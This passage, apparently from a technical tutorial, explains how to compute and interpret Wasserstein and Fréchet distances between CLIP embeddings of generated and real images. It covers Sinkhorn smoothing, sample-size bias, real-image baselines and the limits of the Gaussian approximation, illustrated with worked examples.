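W2² values of 1/3 and 2/3 therefore correspond to the cosines of 0.833 and 0.667 found earlier by matching the pairs by hand. W2² can reach 4 if every match joins opposite points, but it cannot exceed the average squared distance over all pairs. That average is about 1.06 for everyday photographs, whose CLIP embeddings lie in a narrow cone.

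Some reports give W2² and others W2, and the two look very different near zero. *LADI v2* (2024), which presents a dataset of aerial disaster photographs, measures how unfamiliar a test image is by its unsquared distance to the nearest training image, √(2(1 − cosine)) for unit-length CLIP vectors. A cosine of 0.95 gives a distance of 0.32 and a squared distance of 0.10. If a program doesn't scale the embeddings to unit length and they all have length 2, W2² is four times as large as it would be for unit vectors.

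### Finding the best plan

The computation starts with the cost matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between output i and reference image j. With 10,000 images on each side, C has 100 million entries and takes up about 400 megabytes in single precision. With 50,000 on each side, it has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes.

Three images allow only six matchings, but 20 images allow more than two billion billion, so trying them all is hopeless. Exact solvers such as the Hungarian method look for a matching and a proof of its optimality at the same time. The proof consists of a number fᵢ for each output and a number gⱼ for each reference image, chosen so that fᵢ + gⱼ is never greater than Cᵢⱼ. Every matching then costs at least the sum of all these numbers. With outputs at 0°, 60° and 60°, the cost matrix is

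| | Reference at 0° | Reference at 60° | Reference at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at 0° | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Output at 60° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output at 60° | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting every f to 0 and the three g values to 0, 0 and 1 satisfies the condition everywhere. These values add up to 1, so no matching can have a total below 1. The matching found above has a total of 1, so it is the best.

*The broken sample problem revisited* (2025) gives the running time as O(n²d + n³), where d is the number of values in each embedding. The first term is the time to fill the matrix, and the second is the time to solve the matching. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 images makes the first step take 100 times as long and the second 1,000 times as long. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, used exact solvers for samples of up to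 1,000 points. They note that network flow solvers are often faster in practice than the Hungarian method, although the cubic growth remains.

### Entropic smoothing and the Sinkhorn algorithm

For larger sets, a common shortcut is to change the problem slightly so that it becomes easier to solve. The entropic version adds a penalty for concentrating the mass on a few pairs:

OT_ε = min over plans π of Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ

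The second sum is smallest when the mass spreads evenly over the table, and ε controls how much weight this sum gets. When ε is close to 0, the best plan is close to the exact one, and when ε is large, every output sends a little mass to every reference image.

The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this problem by rescaling a table:

1. Replace each cost Cᵢⱼ with the weight exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), so that close pairs get large weights.
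2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to 1/n.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it add up to 1/m. This upsets the row totals a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both right to the desired accuracy.

With outputs at 0°, 60° and 60° and ε = 0.5, step 1 turns the squared distances 0, 1 and 3 into weights of 1, 0.135 and 0.0025. After the first row rescaling, the columns sum to 0.364, 0.564 and 0.072, when each should be 0.333. After the fourth row rescaling, they sum to 0.346, 0.328 and 0.326. In the final plan, the output at 0° sends 87% of its mass to the reference image at 0°, 11% to the one at 60° and 2% to the one at 120°.

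The row and column multipliers play the same role as the numbers f and g in the exact method. *Don't Generate Me* (2021), which trains image generators on private data with a Sinkhorn loss, recovers the plan from them as

πᵢⱼ = (1/n)(1/m) exp((fᵢ + gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε)

Each round takes time proportional to n². For 10,000 images, 50 rounds take about 10 billion simple operations, many of which graphics cards can do in parallel, compared with roughly a trillion for an exact solver. A small ε needs more rounds and can also cause numerical errors. With ε = 0.005, a squared distance of 1 becomes e⁻²⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero at ordinary precision. Storing the logarithms of the weights avoids this. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator with the Sinkhorn algorithm and illustrates its plans using 50 rounds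 and ε set to 0.05 times the standard deviation of the costs.

Smoothing also has a side effect. Even when the outputs are an exact copy of the reference set, the smoothed plan sends some mass to the wrong images and so has a positive cost. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of what each set scores against itself:

S_ε(X, Y) = OT_ε(X, Y) − ½ OT_ε(X, X) − ½ OT_ε(Y, Y)

Two identical sets now score exactly 0. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) presents the divergence as a bridge between the transport distance at small ε and MMD at large ε. With squared distances as costs, the limit at large ε is simply the squared distance between the two means. The choice of ε therefore matters in the example:

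| Outputs | Exact W2² | Cost of the smoothed plan, ε = 0.5 | Sinkhorn divergence, ε = 0.5 | Sinkhorn divergence, very large ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0 | 0.154 | 0 | 0 |
| 0°, 60°, 60° | 0.333 | 0.424 | 0.244 | 0.111 |
| 60°, 60°, 60° | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.433 | 0.111 |

At ε = 0.5 the divergence is smaller than the exact W2² but still ranks the sets correctly. At very large ε, the set with one missing type and the collapsed set get the same score, because their means happen to be equally far from the reference mean. A Sinkhorn score is hard to interpret without its ε, and scores computed with different ε are not comparable.

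A better solver cannot make up for poor embeddings. Van Assel and colleagues computed smoothed plans between the same generated and real images from five ImageNet categories, including golden retrievers and Labradors, and changed only the embedding. The plans failed to pair images of the same category when they used the compressed pixel representation their generator works in, but most of the mass went to the right category when they used embeddings from networks trained on images without labels.

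### Why two samples of the same images are far apart

An evaluation tries to measure the distance between the generator and the source of the real images, but it has only a finite sample from each. Even if the two sources are identical, so that the true distance is zero, the distance between the samples is almost always positive, because two random samples almost never coincide. Differences in means can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out, but a Wasserstein distance is never negative, so every chance difference adds to it. Hung (2026) makes this point in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* about W1, which political scientists use to compare the opinions of voters and politicians, and it applies equally to W2.

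Papp and Sherlock point out that when two samples from the same source contain one image each, W2² averages twice the variance of the source, although the true distance is zero. For the everyday photographs, this average is 1.06, the typical squared distance between two unrelated photographs. Larger samples lower the value because each image has more candidates to match with.

In high dimensions, W2 between two samples of the same source falls very slowly as the sample size n grows. For n points to cover a region of d-dimensional space, each must cover a ball with volume proportional to 1/n, and therefore radius proportional to n^(−1/d). The typical distance to a match shrinks at the same rate, so W2 falls roughly as n^(−1/d). Papp and Sherlock give the corresponding rate for W2², n^(−2/d), for d of 5 or more. The table shows what this rate implies.

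| Dimension d | Fall in W2 when the sample grows tenfold | Growth in the sample needed to halve W2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 32 times |
| 10 | 21% | 1,024 times |
| 50 | 4.5% | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 512 | 0.4% | about 10¹⁵⁴ times |

Two samples from the same distribution can be far apart in W2. Suppose two sets each contain 10,000 unit-length vectors that point in random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of a ViT-B/32 embedding. The cosine between two random vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. A vector's nearest neighbour in the other set is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, at a cosine of 0.17. The squared distance between them is therefore about 1.66, compared with 2 for a pair chosen at random. W2² cannot be smaller than the average squared distance to the nearest neighbour, so it is at least about 1.66 for these two sets. With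 a million vectors in each set, the nearest neighbour would still be at a squared distance of about 1.57.

Real embeddings are less extreme because they do not fill the space evenly. According to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026), if the data lie on a flat k-dimensional subspace, the W1 distance between a sample and its source behaves as it would in k dimensions. Van Assel and colleagues estimated how many dimensions their embeddings effectively use from how the variance is spread across directions. Their measure, the effective rank, equals k if k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. It was between 50 and 87 for their embeddings, which came from networks that pass 1,280 numbers between layers.

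These embeddings are not CLIP's, and the effective rank only roughly approximates the dimension in the formula. Van Assel and colleagues also found that squeezing the compressed pixel representation into fewer directions reduced its effective rank by up to a factor of 40 without making the plans more stable across samples. Even if the effective dimension were 50, the distance would fall by less than 5% for each tenfold increase in sample size. In a CLIP evaluation with 10,000 or 50,000 images, the W2 between two sets of real photographs should therefore be substantial.

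This leftover distance can reverse a ranking. The repeated image from the previous section has an average cosine of 0.69 with the photographs, so a generator that produces only that image gets a W2² of about 0.63 at any sample size. A perfect generator gets 1.06 with a sample of one image, and it beats the repeated image only once the sample is large enough for matched photographs to have an average cosine above 0.69. The repeated average face in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* benefited partly from the same effect.

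Papp and Sherlock note that the estimate varies little from sample to sample, so repeated measurements can give nearly the same value even when that value is far too high.

### The real-against-real baseline

A W2² score is easier to interpret next to a real-against-real baseline measured at the same sample size. For example, if an evaluation compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 reference images, the baseline is the W2² between another 10,000 real images and the same reference images, computed with the same encoder, preprocessing and solver. If the generator scores 0.55 and the baseline is 0.50, the generator does nearly as well as real images do at this sample size, although 0.55 looks poor by itself.

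The baseline has to use the same sample sizes as the evaluation. Hung criticises a procedure that splits the baseline sample into two halves and uses the distance between them as the benchmark. Each half is smaller than the full sample, and the comparison group may have a different size, so the benchmark does not show the distance the full comparison would give by chance. If an evaluation compares 10,000 generated images with 50,000 reference images, the baseline needs to compare 10,000 real images with the same 50,000.

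The baseline images also have to be different from the reference images. An image that appears in both sets can be matched to itself at zero distance, which makes the baseline too low. For the same reason, a generator that copies its training set can score below the baseline when the training set is the reference.

The benchmark also has to be measured again for each dataset and encoder. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process* points out that the value of W1 to expect when two sources are identical depends on the source itself, unlike that of some classical statistics, so it can't be looked up in a standard table.

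Subtracting the baseline gives a corrected score, W2²(generated, reference) − W2²(other real, reference), which averages zero for a perfect generator. Papp and Sherlock proved that the score is also correct on average when the generated distribution is a shifted version of the real one. If the generated images are more spread out than the real ones, in a specific technical sense, the score is too high on average, and if they are less spread out, it is too low. For the repeated image, with one image per sample, the corrected score is 0.63 − 1.06 = −0.43, although the true W2² is 0.63. A clearly negative score therefore suggests lost variety or copying, not high quality.

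A fairer correction also accounts for the spread of the generated set. *Stochastic Runge-Kutta Accelerates Langevin Monte Carlo and Beyond* (2019), a paper on methods for drawing random samples, corrects W2² with extra independent samples from both distributions. The corrected estimate is unbiased when the two distributions are equal, but not in general, and in the paper's tests it became more accurate as they grew closer. Berthet and colleagues apply a similar correction to the Sinkhorn divergence. They split each set into two halves, then subtract half the distance between the two generated halves and half the distance between the two real halves. For the repeated image, with one image per half and no smoothing, this gives 0.63 − 0 − 0.53 = 0.10, which is positive but still far below 0.63.

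The ordinary Sinkhorn divergence does not remove the sampling error, because it compares each set with itself. When ε is small, each image matches itself at almost zero distance, so almost nothing is subtracted. Berthet and colleagues found that comparing independent halves of each set worked better in practice, though it takes twice as many images. In their tests with Inception embeddings, the divergence needed a somewhat smaller sample than FID, not counting the doubling.

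The baseline can also support a formal test. Berthet and colleagues draw many samples and count how often two sets of real images are at least as far apart as a real set and a generated one. If this happens often, the sample is too small to distinguish the generator from the real source using this measure. Hung recommends a permutation test, which pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the images at random into groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance each time. These distances show what to expect if the sources do not differ.

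The more familiar bootstrap does not do this. It resamples images with replacement from the two sets and recomputes the distance to see how much it varies. Hung explains that the resampled sets keep the chance differences between the original sets, so the resulting range tends to fall around the inflated value. The usual bootstrap correction for bias can even produce a negative distance.

### Published uses on CLIP embeddings

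Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, use W2 to compare generators with one another, to find out whether a commercial image service secretly runs on a modified copy of a protected model. They give each model 42 prompts that leave the subject open, such as "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal", and generate 30 images per prompt. CLIP turns each image into a list of probabilities over possible subjects, such as kinds of animal. For each prompt, they compute W2 between the suspect's 30 lists and those of each of six base models, and choose the closest base model.

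This procedure identified the right family for all 13 modified models. Its estimated accuracy per prompt ranged from 66% to 98%, compared with 17% for guessing. W2 also worked better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares probabilities category by category and ignores how far apart the lists are. On the four models for which Lee and colleagues report both, W2's accuracy was 14 to 55 percentage points higher. They did not use raw CLIP embeddings, because these grouped models by visual style, which modification changes, instead of by family.

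Thirty images per set is a very small sample, but picking the nearest of several candidates at equal sample sizes is easier than measuring a distance. Much of the distance added by small samples is common to all six comparisons. It doesn't cancel completely, because small samples add less distance for a base model with little variety, which can make that model look closer than it is.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) rewrites prompts so that a generator shows a wider range of people, and uses W2 to check that each image still fits its prompt. One set contains the CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of the image's patches, all with equal mass. The other contains the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (words and word fragments), with more mass on tokens that receive more of the text encoder's attention. The average W2² changed by 0.0011 after rewriting, and the paper concludes that the images still match their prompts.

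That conclusion is hard to judge without a comparison value, such as the W2² between an image and an unrelated prompt. CLIP places images and captions in separate cones, so part of the distance may be present for any image and any text. A related table in the paper uses one minus the cosine as the transport cost and reports values of about 0.75, which means the average matched cosine is about 0.25. Patch embeddings also don't reliably indicate what a patch shows, as *CLIP Tricks You* found. Even if this use of W2 works as a test of prompts, it compares one picture with one sentence and does not measure how closely a generator matches its training set.

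Evaluators usually replace exact W2 with a measure that takes less compute. *APEX* (2026) compares sets of CLIP or DINOv2 image embeddings using sliced W2, which averages distances between one-dimensional projections of the two sets. FD-CLIP treats the two sets as Gaussian distributions, for which W2² has a closed form.

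## The Gaussian approximation and the Fréchet distance on CLIP features

Computing W2² exactly requires comparing every output with every reference image, and even then two samples from the same source look far apart. The Fréchet distance (FD) avoids the search for a matching. It replaces each set of embeddings with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution fully determined by its mean and covariance, and uses a formula to compute W2² between the two Gaussians.

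### The formula

Let μr and Σr be the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings, and μg and Σg those of the generated ones. Then

FD = ‖μr − μg‖² + tr( Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½ )

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr Σr is the total variance of the reference set. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, a matrix that gives ΣrΣg when multiplied by itself. The Fréchet distance is called FID when computed on Inception embeddings and FD-CLIP when computed on CLIP embeddings.

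Despite their names, FD and FID are squared distances, so when FID falls from 20 to 10, the distance itself falls by only 29%.

The first part of the formula, the mean term, is the squared distance between the two means. Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, prove that this term separates exactly from the rest for distributions of any shape. They write the difference between two matched points as the difference between the means plus the difference between the points' deviations from their means. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations do. The mean term therefore adds the same amount to the average squared distance under every transport plan, and only the contribution from the centred distributions depends on the plan.

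The second part, the covariance term, measures how far apart the centred sets are. In one dimension it reduces to (σr − σg)², the squared difference between the two standard deviations. In more dimensions it also depends on how the numbers vary together. The earlier collections A, (1, 1) and (3, 3), and B, (1, 3) and (3, 1), have the same means and variances but different covariances. The product ΣAΣB is zero, so FD = 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. The exact W2² is also 4, since each point of A is 2 away from each point of B.

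When a generator repeats a single image, the covariance term usually makes up most of W2². The repeated image considered earlier, whose CLIP embedding points towards the average of the everyday photographs, has a W2² of 0.63 from them. The mean term contributes only about 0.10, and the other 0.53 is the total variance of the photographs, none of which the generator reproduces.

### From images to a score

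Computing FD-CLIP takes five steps:

1. Resize and crop both sets of images in the same way, and save them in the same format. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that differences in resizing and compression alone can change FID considerably.
2. Pass every image through the same CLIP image encoder, and divide either all the vectors by their length or none of them.
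3. Compute the mean and covariance of each set. A program can accumulate these in batches, and it needs to process the reference set only once.
4. Multiply the two covariance tables, find the eigenvalues of the product, and add up their square roots. The sum is the trace of the matrix square root.
5. Add the mean term and the covariance term.

Many papers write the matrix root as (Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½ instead. Hamm and Korzeniowski prove that both versions give the same trace, because the two products have the same eigenvalues.

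Like W2², FD-CLIP depends on the encoder and on the length of the vectors, so an FD-CLIP of 0.3 is not directly comparable with an FID of 15.

### A worked example

The three reference images at 0°, 60° and 120° on a circle of radius 1 have the mean (0.333, 0.577). If the outputs lie at 0°, 60° and 60°, their mean is (0.667, 0.577), so the mean term is 0.333² = 0.111. Dividing by the number of points, 3, gives the covariance tables

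| | Reference set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first number | 0.389 | 0.056 |
| Variance of the second number | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Covariance | −0.192 | −0.096 |

The total variances are 0.556 and 0.222. The product of the two covariance matrices has eigenvalues 0.086 and 0, whose square roots add up to 0.294. The covariance term is therefore 0.556 + 0.222 − 2 × 0.294 = 0.190. Adding the squared distance between the means, 0.111, gives FD = 0.301. The exact W2² is 1/3.

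One eigenvalue is zero because the three outputs occupy only two positions and so vary along a single line. The formula still applies because, according to *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021), it gives W2 between any two Gaussians, including those with zero variance in some directions.

The same calculation for the other sets of outputs gives:

| Outputs | Mean term | Covariance term | FD | Exact W2² |
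|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0°, 60°, 60° | 0.111 | 0.190 | 0.301 | 0.333 |
| 60°, 60°, 60° | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0°, 60°, 120°, 240° | 0.174 | 0.273 | 0.447 | 0.833 |

FD equals W2² for the collapsed set because only one transport plan exists when all the outputs are identical. For the set with a stray output at 240°, FD is little more than half of W2². This set is worse than the collapsed set by W2² but better by FD.

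### Gelbrich's bound

FD is never larger than W2² in the table, and the same is true for any two distributions with finite variance. *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (Ansari and Rüschendorf, 2026) states this result, known as Gelbrich's bound.

For the centred sets, the mean squared distance between points matched by a transport plan is tr Σr + tr Σg − 2 tr K, where K is the cross-covariance matrix of the matched points. The optimal plan therefore maximises tr K. In one dimension, tr K is at most σrσg, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. In more dimensions, it is at most the trace of (ΣrΣg)^½. Substituting this limit into the formula gives the covariance term of FD, which is therefore a lower bound for every plan. Between two Gaussians, some plan always attains this bound. Three points can be matched with three others in only a few ways, and in the example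 with outputs at 0°, 60° and 60°, none of them attains it.

The bound can also be exact for other distributions. Hamm and Korzeniowski give the condition under which a transport plan reaches it, which in effect requires the generated set to be a copy of the real one, shifted and stretched along perpendicular axes. Ansari and Rüschendorf cite the related case of distributions that have elliptical contours and the same profile from centre to edge.

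FD can be far below the true W2² when the profiles differ. In one of Ansari and Rüschendorf's 100-dimensional examples, it is about 3,300 below the W2² between a Gaussian and a Student-t distribution, which has many more extreme values. If the two have the same mean and covariance, FD is zero and each has a total variance of 10,000, so the true W2² is about a third of the total variance.

The bound is guaranteed only if W2² and the covariances are computed from the same points, with a divisor of n for the covariances. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, to correct for estimating the mean from the same sample. With three points, this raises FD for the outputs at 0°, 60° and 60° to 0.396, above the exact W2² of 0.333. With 10,000 images, the change is 0.01%.

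A large FD therefore guarantees that the two sets of embeddings are far apart, but they can also be far apart when the FD is small.

### Different sets with the same mean and covariance

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) gives a two-dimensional example where FD misses the difference between two distributions. The reference is a round Gaussian, and the second distribution is a mixture of four Gaussians that all start identical to the reference. The four components then move apart in steps, while the mixture's overall mean and covariance are held fixed. FD stays at 0 throughout, while MMD, which uses average similarities between points, rises from 0 to 244.9.

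One such mixture puts the four centres at (±a, ±a) and gives each component a variance of 1 − a² in both directions. The mixture's variance in each direction is then a² + (1 − a²) = 1 for every a, the same as the reference. At a = 1, the components shrink to four points, which might correspond to a generator that could make only four pictures. The optimal transport plan moves each reference point to the mixture point in its own quadrant, so W2² is about 0.81, or 40% of the reference's total variance of 2, while FD is exactly zero.

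Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, produced the same failure with real embeddings and with actual images. Chen first compared 2,500 real CIFAR-10 images with an artificial set of two clusters in Inception's embedding space, adjusted to have the same mean and covariance as the real sample. The artificial set got an FID of 0.003, while a second sample of real images got 19.5. Chen then changed the pixels of 512 random-noise images until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for other real photographs.

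These scores partly reflect how Chen built the sets. The artificial sets match one particular sample of real images, including its chance peculiarities, while a fresh real sample has different ones. When Chen drew from a fixed two-cluster distribution with the right mean and covariance, the artificial sets no longer scored better than real images. Their FID was 24.5, against 24.3 for real images, with 2,000 images per set, and 2.00 against 1.99 with 25,000, so FID could not separate the two even with the larger sample.

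Both experiments used Inception embeddings, but the argument applies to any encoder, because FD-CLIP also depends only on means and covariances. An ordinary generator is unlikely to match these by accident while producing noise, but the risk is greater if developers optimise a generator against the score.

### Whether CLIP embeddings are Gaussian

The two best-known tests of whether CLIP embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution seem to contradict each other. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) compared 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings with 2,048-dimensional Inception embeddings. They projected each set onto 1,000 random directions, ran a standard normality test on each projection, and averaged the p-values. A p-value close to zero means a sample from a true Gaussian would rarely look this far from Gaussian.

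| Images | Average p-value, CLIP | Average p-value, Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 0.016 | about 10⁻¹⁹² |
| Dogs | 0.189 | about 10⁻³¹ |
| Celebrity faces | 0.067 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | about 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Synthetic ImageNet-like images | 0.133 | 0.005 |

Betzalel and colleagues concluded that CLIP embeddings suit the Fréchet distance better than Inception embeddings and recommended replacing Inception with CLIP in FID. They also fitted a Gaussian to each model's embeddings of 20,000 real images of wild animals and looked at the generated images with the lowest probability under each Gaussian. Many of the images found using CLIP looked defective, while most of those found using Inception looked like valid pictures.

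Jayasumana and colleagues ran three multivariate normality tests on the Inception and CLIP embeddings of 30,000 COCO photographs. Both sets of embeddings failed all three tests, with p-values of virtually zero.

Both results can be true, because random projections can look Gaussian even when the embeddings are not. Suppose each embedding consisted of 512 independent numbers, each either +1 or −1. The embeddings would not be Gaussian, since each number takes only two values. But a projection onto a random direction is a weighted sum of 512 independent terms, which is close to bell-shaped. A multivariate test also examines how the numbers depend on one another, and with 30,000 images it can detect quite small departures from a Gaussian.

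Betzalel and colleagues' results also show that CLIP embeddings are not exactly Gaussian. Truly Gaussian data would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, but CLIP's averages were all below 0.2. The evidence still supports the claim that CLIP embeddings are closer to Gaussian than Inception embeddings, at least in a typical direction.

For judging a generator, the shape of each set matters less than the difference between the two shapes. Even if real and generated embeddings are both far from Gaussian, FD still equals W2² when one set is a shifted and stretched version of the other. And although CLIP embeddings are more regular, generated ones can still differ from real ones in ways that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. Neither study measured how often this happens with CLIP embeddings of real generators' output. Jayasumana and colleagues avoid the question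 by using CMMD, which needs no Gaussian assumption.

### Bias from a limited number of images

The Gaussian approximation has a large advantage when the sample is limited. Two sets of 10,000 random unit vectors in 512 dimensions have a W2² of at least 1.66, even though they come from the same distribution. Their FD is only about 0.03, because FD depends only on the means and covariances, which 10,000 points determine quite well. However, FD doesn't detect any other differences in the shapes of the distributions.

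Like W2², FD is nevertheless too high on average, because chance differences between samples add to it instead of cancelling out. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that for N generated images and a fixed reference set

average FD at N images ≈ true FD + K/N

where K is a constant that depends on the generator. Chen's comparisons of real images with other real images follow the same pattern closely. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set, 19.5 with 2,500 and 1.99 with 25,000, and in all three cases the FID multiplied by the number of images is about 49,000. The true distance is zero, so all of these scores are bias.

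If K were the same for every generator, rankings at a fixed N would still be correct on average. But a generator with less variety tends to have a smaller K. Suppose the embeddings consist of 768 independent Gaussian numbers, each with a variance of 1 in the reference set, whose mean and covariance are known exactly. A generator that has the right mean but a standard deviation of σ in every direction then gets an average score of roughly

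d(1 − σ)² + σ d(d + 1)/(4N) + σ² d/N

with d = 768. The first part is the true FD, and the others come from errors in the estimated covariance and mean. The formula is accurate only if N is much larger than d. A perfect generator (σ = 1) scores 14.84 with 10,000 images, while a generator whose standard deviation is 1% too small scores 14.77 and appears better. With 50,000 images the scores are 2.97 and 3.02, which is the right order. The two change places at roughly 19,000 images, or at about 4,000 if the standard deviation is 5% too small. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so these thresholds should be lower in practice.

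Chong and Forsyth observed such reversals between real generators. They trained the same GAN architecture twice on the same data, and which of the two got the lower FID depended on the number of images used to compute it. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives an example with two artificial models whose true distances from the reference were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the second was better. With 50,000 samples, the average estimates were 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the first model had the lower estimate in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the second had the lower estimate every time.

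Chong and Forsyth remove most of the bias by extrapolation:

1. Generate a pool of images, for example 50,000, and embed them all.
2. Compute FD on random subsets of different sizes, such as 15 sizes from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. Plot the scores against 1/N and fit a straight line.
4. Read off the value at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images.

If FD is 24 with 10,000 images and 20 with 50,000, the line through these points is 19 + 50,000/N, so the extrapolated value, FD∞, is 19. Chong and Forsyth checked the method by predicting FID at 100,000 images from a pool of 50,000, and the predictions agreed closely with the measured values. Spacing the sample sizes evenly in N worked better than spacing them evenly in 1/N, which put most of the points at small, noisy sample sizes. Drawing the generator's random inputs from an evenly spaced sequence also made the estimates more stable.

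Betzalel and colleagues provide some independent support. They sampled 100,000 images from a model that can calculate the exact probability of each one, trained other models on them, and measured how far each model's probabilities were from the true ones. The ranking by this measure had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 with the ranking by FID and 0.81 with the ranking by FID∞, where 1 means identical order.

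Extrapolation removes only the bias caused by the number of generated images. If the reference set is a small sample, its sampling error remains in the score. Extrapolation also does not correct for the Gaussian assumption, since FD∞ stayed at zero in the four-Gaussian example too.

CLIP embeddings are shorter than Inception's, which should reduce the bias at a given sample size. The covariance matrix of a 768-dimensional CLIP embedding has about 295,000 distinct entries, compared with 2.1 million for Inception. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID needed more than 20,000 images to be reliable for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text. That threshold may not hold for FD-CLIP, so it is worth computing a baseline distance between two sets of real images at the same sample size here too.

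### Fewer images than dimensions

The covariance matrix estimated from n images has rank at most n − 1, so the sample's embeddings vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. With 500 images and 768 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in at least 269 independent directions. The source does vary in these directions, but the sample contains no information about how much.

Two small samples of real images also lack variance in different directions, so their covariances differ and the baseline rises. Chen compared 450 ImageNet photographs with 450 others from the same ten categories and got an FID of 70.3 with Inception's 2,048-dimensional features. Images from the generator BigGAN scored between 88.7 and 101.6 at the same sample size, so most of each score came from sampling error.

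Small samples can also make the software fail. Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that many programs compute the matrix root of ΣrΣg with a general-purpose routine, which can return spurious imaginary numbers when a covariance matrix has no variance in some directions. One widely used program for protein structures fails with 32 structures in 32 dimensions but runs with 40 structures. Computing the root from eigenvalues avoids the failure, but the estimate remains poor because the sample still lacks variance in those directions.

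### Which directions the distance comes from

A single score says nothing about how the generated images differ from the reference. Lee and Kim recover part of this information from the means and covariances that produced the score. The optimal plan between two Gaussians is a map that sends each reference embedding x to one point:

T(x) = μg + A(x − μr), with A = Σr^(−½) (Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½ Σr^(−½)

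The map moves the centre and stretches the cloud. FD is the average of ‖x − T(x)‖² over the reference Gaussian. For a direction w, given as a vector of length 1, Lee and Kim define the directional Fréchet distance as

FD(w) = average of ( w · (x − T(x)) )²

The directional distance measures only movement along w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a movement is the sum of its squared components along any full set of perpendicular axes, so the directional distances along those axes add up to FD. Lee and Kim choose the axes that concentrate the distance in as few directions as possible, which are the eigenvectors of the matrix of average products of the displacements' components.

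In the example with outputs at 0°, 60° and 60°, the horizontal axis accounts for 0.283 of the total of 0.301 and the vertical axis for 0.018. This split matches the actual difference, because the missing image type at 120° lies directly to the left of the doubled output at 60°.

Lee and Kim applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, where two metrics give conflicting results when the model takes more steps to turn noise into a picture. More steps raise each image's score from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, but they also raise FID against COCO, which normally indicates a worse generator. Lee and Kim generated one image per caption for 30,000 COCO captions, at eight settings from 15 to 50 steps.

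At 50 steps, FID was 14.6. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. The first direction also accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in FID as the number of steps grew. It lies almost exactly along the line between the two means, so its contribution comes mostly from a shift of the whole set and much less from a change in variety.

These directions are in Inception's embedding space, and Lee and Kim used CLIP only to name them. They wrote a pair of opposing descriptions for each of 24 concepts, such as brightness or crowd density. One pair described a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They then used CLIP to rank the COCO photographs by how much better each fitted one description than the other. The direction for each concept was the difference between the average Inception embeddings of the top and bottom 10%. The leading direction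 was best described as a move from cluttered scenes to simple compositions. Stable Diffusion's images were simpler than COCO's, and using more steps made them simpler still.

The name only approximately describes the leading direction, which has a cosine of 0.74 with the weighted combination of concepts and 0.67 with the direction for simple composition alone. Simple composition alone accounts for 10.9% of FID and about two-fifths of its rise. The two-thirds figure is a share of the net change. The contributions of the first 440 or so directions rose by a total of 1.62 times the net change, while the rest fell, partly because extra steps slightly reduced the variety of the images.

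Lee and Kim repeated the analysis at 50 steps with DINOv2 embeddings. The leading direction again corresponded to simple composition and accounted for 14.0% of the distance, though the concepts described it less well (cosine 0.41). They did not decompose FD-CLIP, so the 24% and two-thirds figures are not estimates for it.

Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with six reference sets, using captions from each, and found that the effect of extra steps depended on the set. FID rose with the number of steps for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, stayed nearly flat for a collection of highly rated Midjourney images, and fell for two collections of face portraits. The average generated image moved in a broadly similar direction each time, towards the face portraits and away from the COCO photographs. The captions also differed between the six comparisons, but the similar movement suggests that the reference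 images explain much of why FID rose for some sets and fell for others.

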